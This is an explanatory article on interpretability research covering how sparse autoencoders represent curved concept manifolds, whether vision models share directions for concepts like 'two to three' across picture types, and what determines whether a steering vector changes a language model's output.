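A sparse autoencoder describes activations with a list of single vectors, even when the concept is a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways this can work. In *capture*, a small fixed group of vectors spans the subspace that contains the whole manifold. In *tiling*, each vector covers one stretch of the manifold, such as a single day. The worst case is *dilution*, in which many redundant vectors overlap and no small group covers the manifold.

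Five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. Rebuilding a manifold took many more vectors than it has dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some vectors that were active for years with the same last digit and others for years in the same decade. Someone labelling these vectors one at a time would probably not notice that they belong to one ordered timeline.

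Tiling could help explain why SAEs find different vectors when researchers retrain them, since many sets of tiles cover the same circle equally well. It could also explain why steering with a single SAE vector is often unreliable, since moving activations far along one vector takes them off the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues group vectors by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. This recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Cosine similarity didn't identify the groups, because vectors for distant parts of the same curve can point in quite different directions. The researchers consider their method a workaround and call for tools that detect manifolds directly.

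### The same number in different pictures

Even a concept that looks simple can have several directions. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied ten changes in 46 image networks, including the change from two to three in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

For each kind of picture, they paired images of "two" with the most similar images of "three" and took the difference in activations. They then measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the average of the others, and between each difference and the average from another kind of picture. The table shows how often the similarity was significantly higher than for random pairs.

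| Change | Same kind of picture | Different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

The first column is a weak test because the average difference between paired images equals the difference between the two groups' means, however the images are paired. Whenever those means differ, the individual differences will tend to point in the same direction as the average. The second column is more informative. A dog looks much the same in a photograph and a sketch, and age shows as wrinkles on both faces and hands, but three fingers look nothing like the digit 3.

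The results also differed between networks. In a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs, the cosine similarities for "two to three" were 0.45–0.59 within each kind of picture, but no significant value between different kinds was above 0.05. In SigLIP, which learns to match images with text, they were 0.65–0.86 within kinds and 0.17–0.54 between them. Networks with stronger directions within each kind of picture also tended to have directions that carried over better to other kinds. A vector for "three" learned only from handwritten digits may therefore represent "the digit 3" in one network and something closer to the number three in another.

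### What makes a direction usable for steering

A vector can represent a concept well and still fail to steer the model. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) break down the effect of a small step on the total probability *P* of words that express the concept:

change in *P* ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

- **Capacity** is the standard deviation of the changes that the step causes in the model's word scores, with each word weighted by its probability. It is zero if the later layers ignore the step.
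- **Responsiveness** is √(*P*(1 − *P*)), which is small when the concept's words are either very unlikely or almost certain.
- **Alignment** is the correlation between the changes in the word scores and whether a word belongs to the concept. If it is negative, the step suppresses the concept.

Suppose *P* is 0.2 and the step raises the scores of the concept's words at a rate of 1 without changing the other scores. Capacity and responsiveness are then both 0.4 and alignment is 1, so *P* rises at a rate of 0.16. If *P* were 0.01, with the same capacity and alignment, it would rise at a rate of only 0.04.

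Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. As long as the text remained reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words already in the model's top 2.5%. So a failed attempt at steering isn't good evidence that the concept lacks a direction, because the concept may not have fit the sentence.

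Only about 1% of the dimensions of activation space had much capacity, and these directions varied with the context. Differences of means had 26% more capacity than the vectors of linear probes, which is consistent with Pahde and colleagues' advice to use differences of means for changing a concept. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions with high capacity, steering improved by 17–118%, depending on the model, and accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. The direction that promoted a concept most also varied between contexts, so one fixed vector is a compromise even for a yes-or-no concept.

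### Concepts that suit a single direction

A single direction suits a concept that is either present or absent, such as refusal, or that varies along one scale, such as sentiment. In both cases, the concept must change the activations in much the same way across inputs. Cyclical concepts such as days need at least two directions. For a broad category such as animals, one vector may be enough to recognise text about an animal, but producing the full variety of animals also requires a centre and some spread around it.

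Researchers can test whether one direction is enough by computing the difference of means separately for different parts of the data and comparing the resulting vectors. If the vectors point in similar directions and each part has enough examples, one direction is a fair summary of the concept. If each vector works well on its own part but the vectors point in different directions, the concept needs a subspace, a region or a separate vector for each kind of input. In the circle of days, for example, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday both mean "one day later", but their cosine similarity is −0.90.
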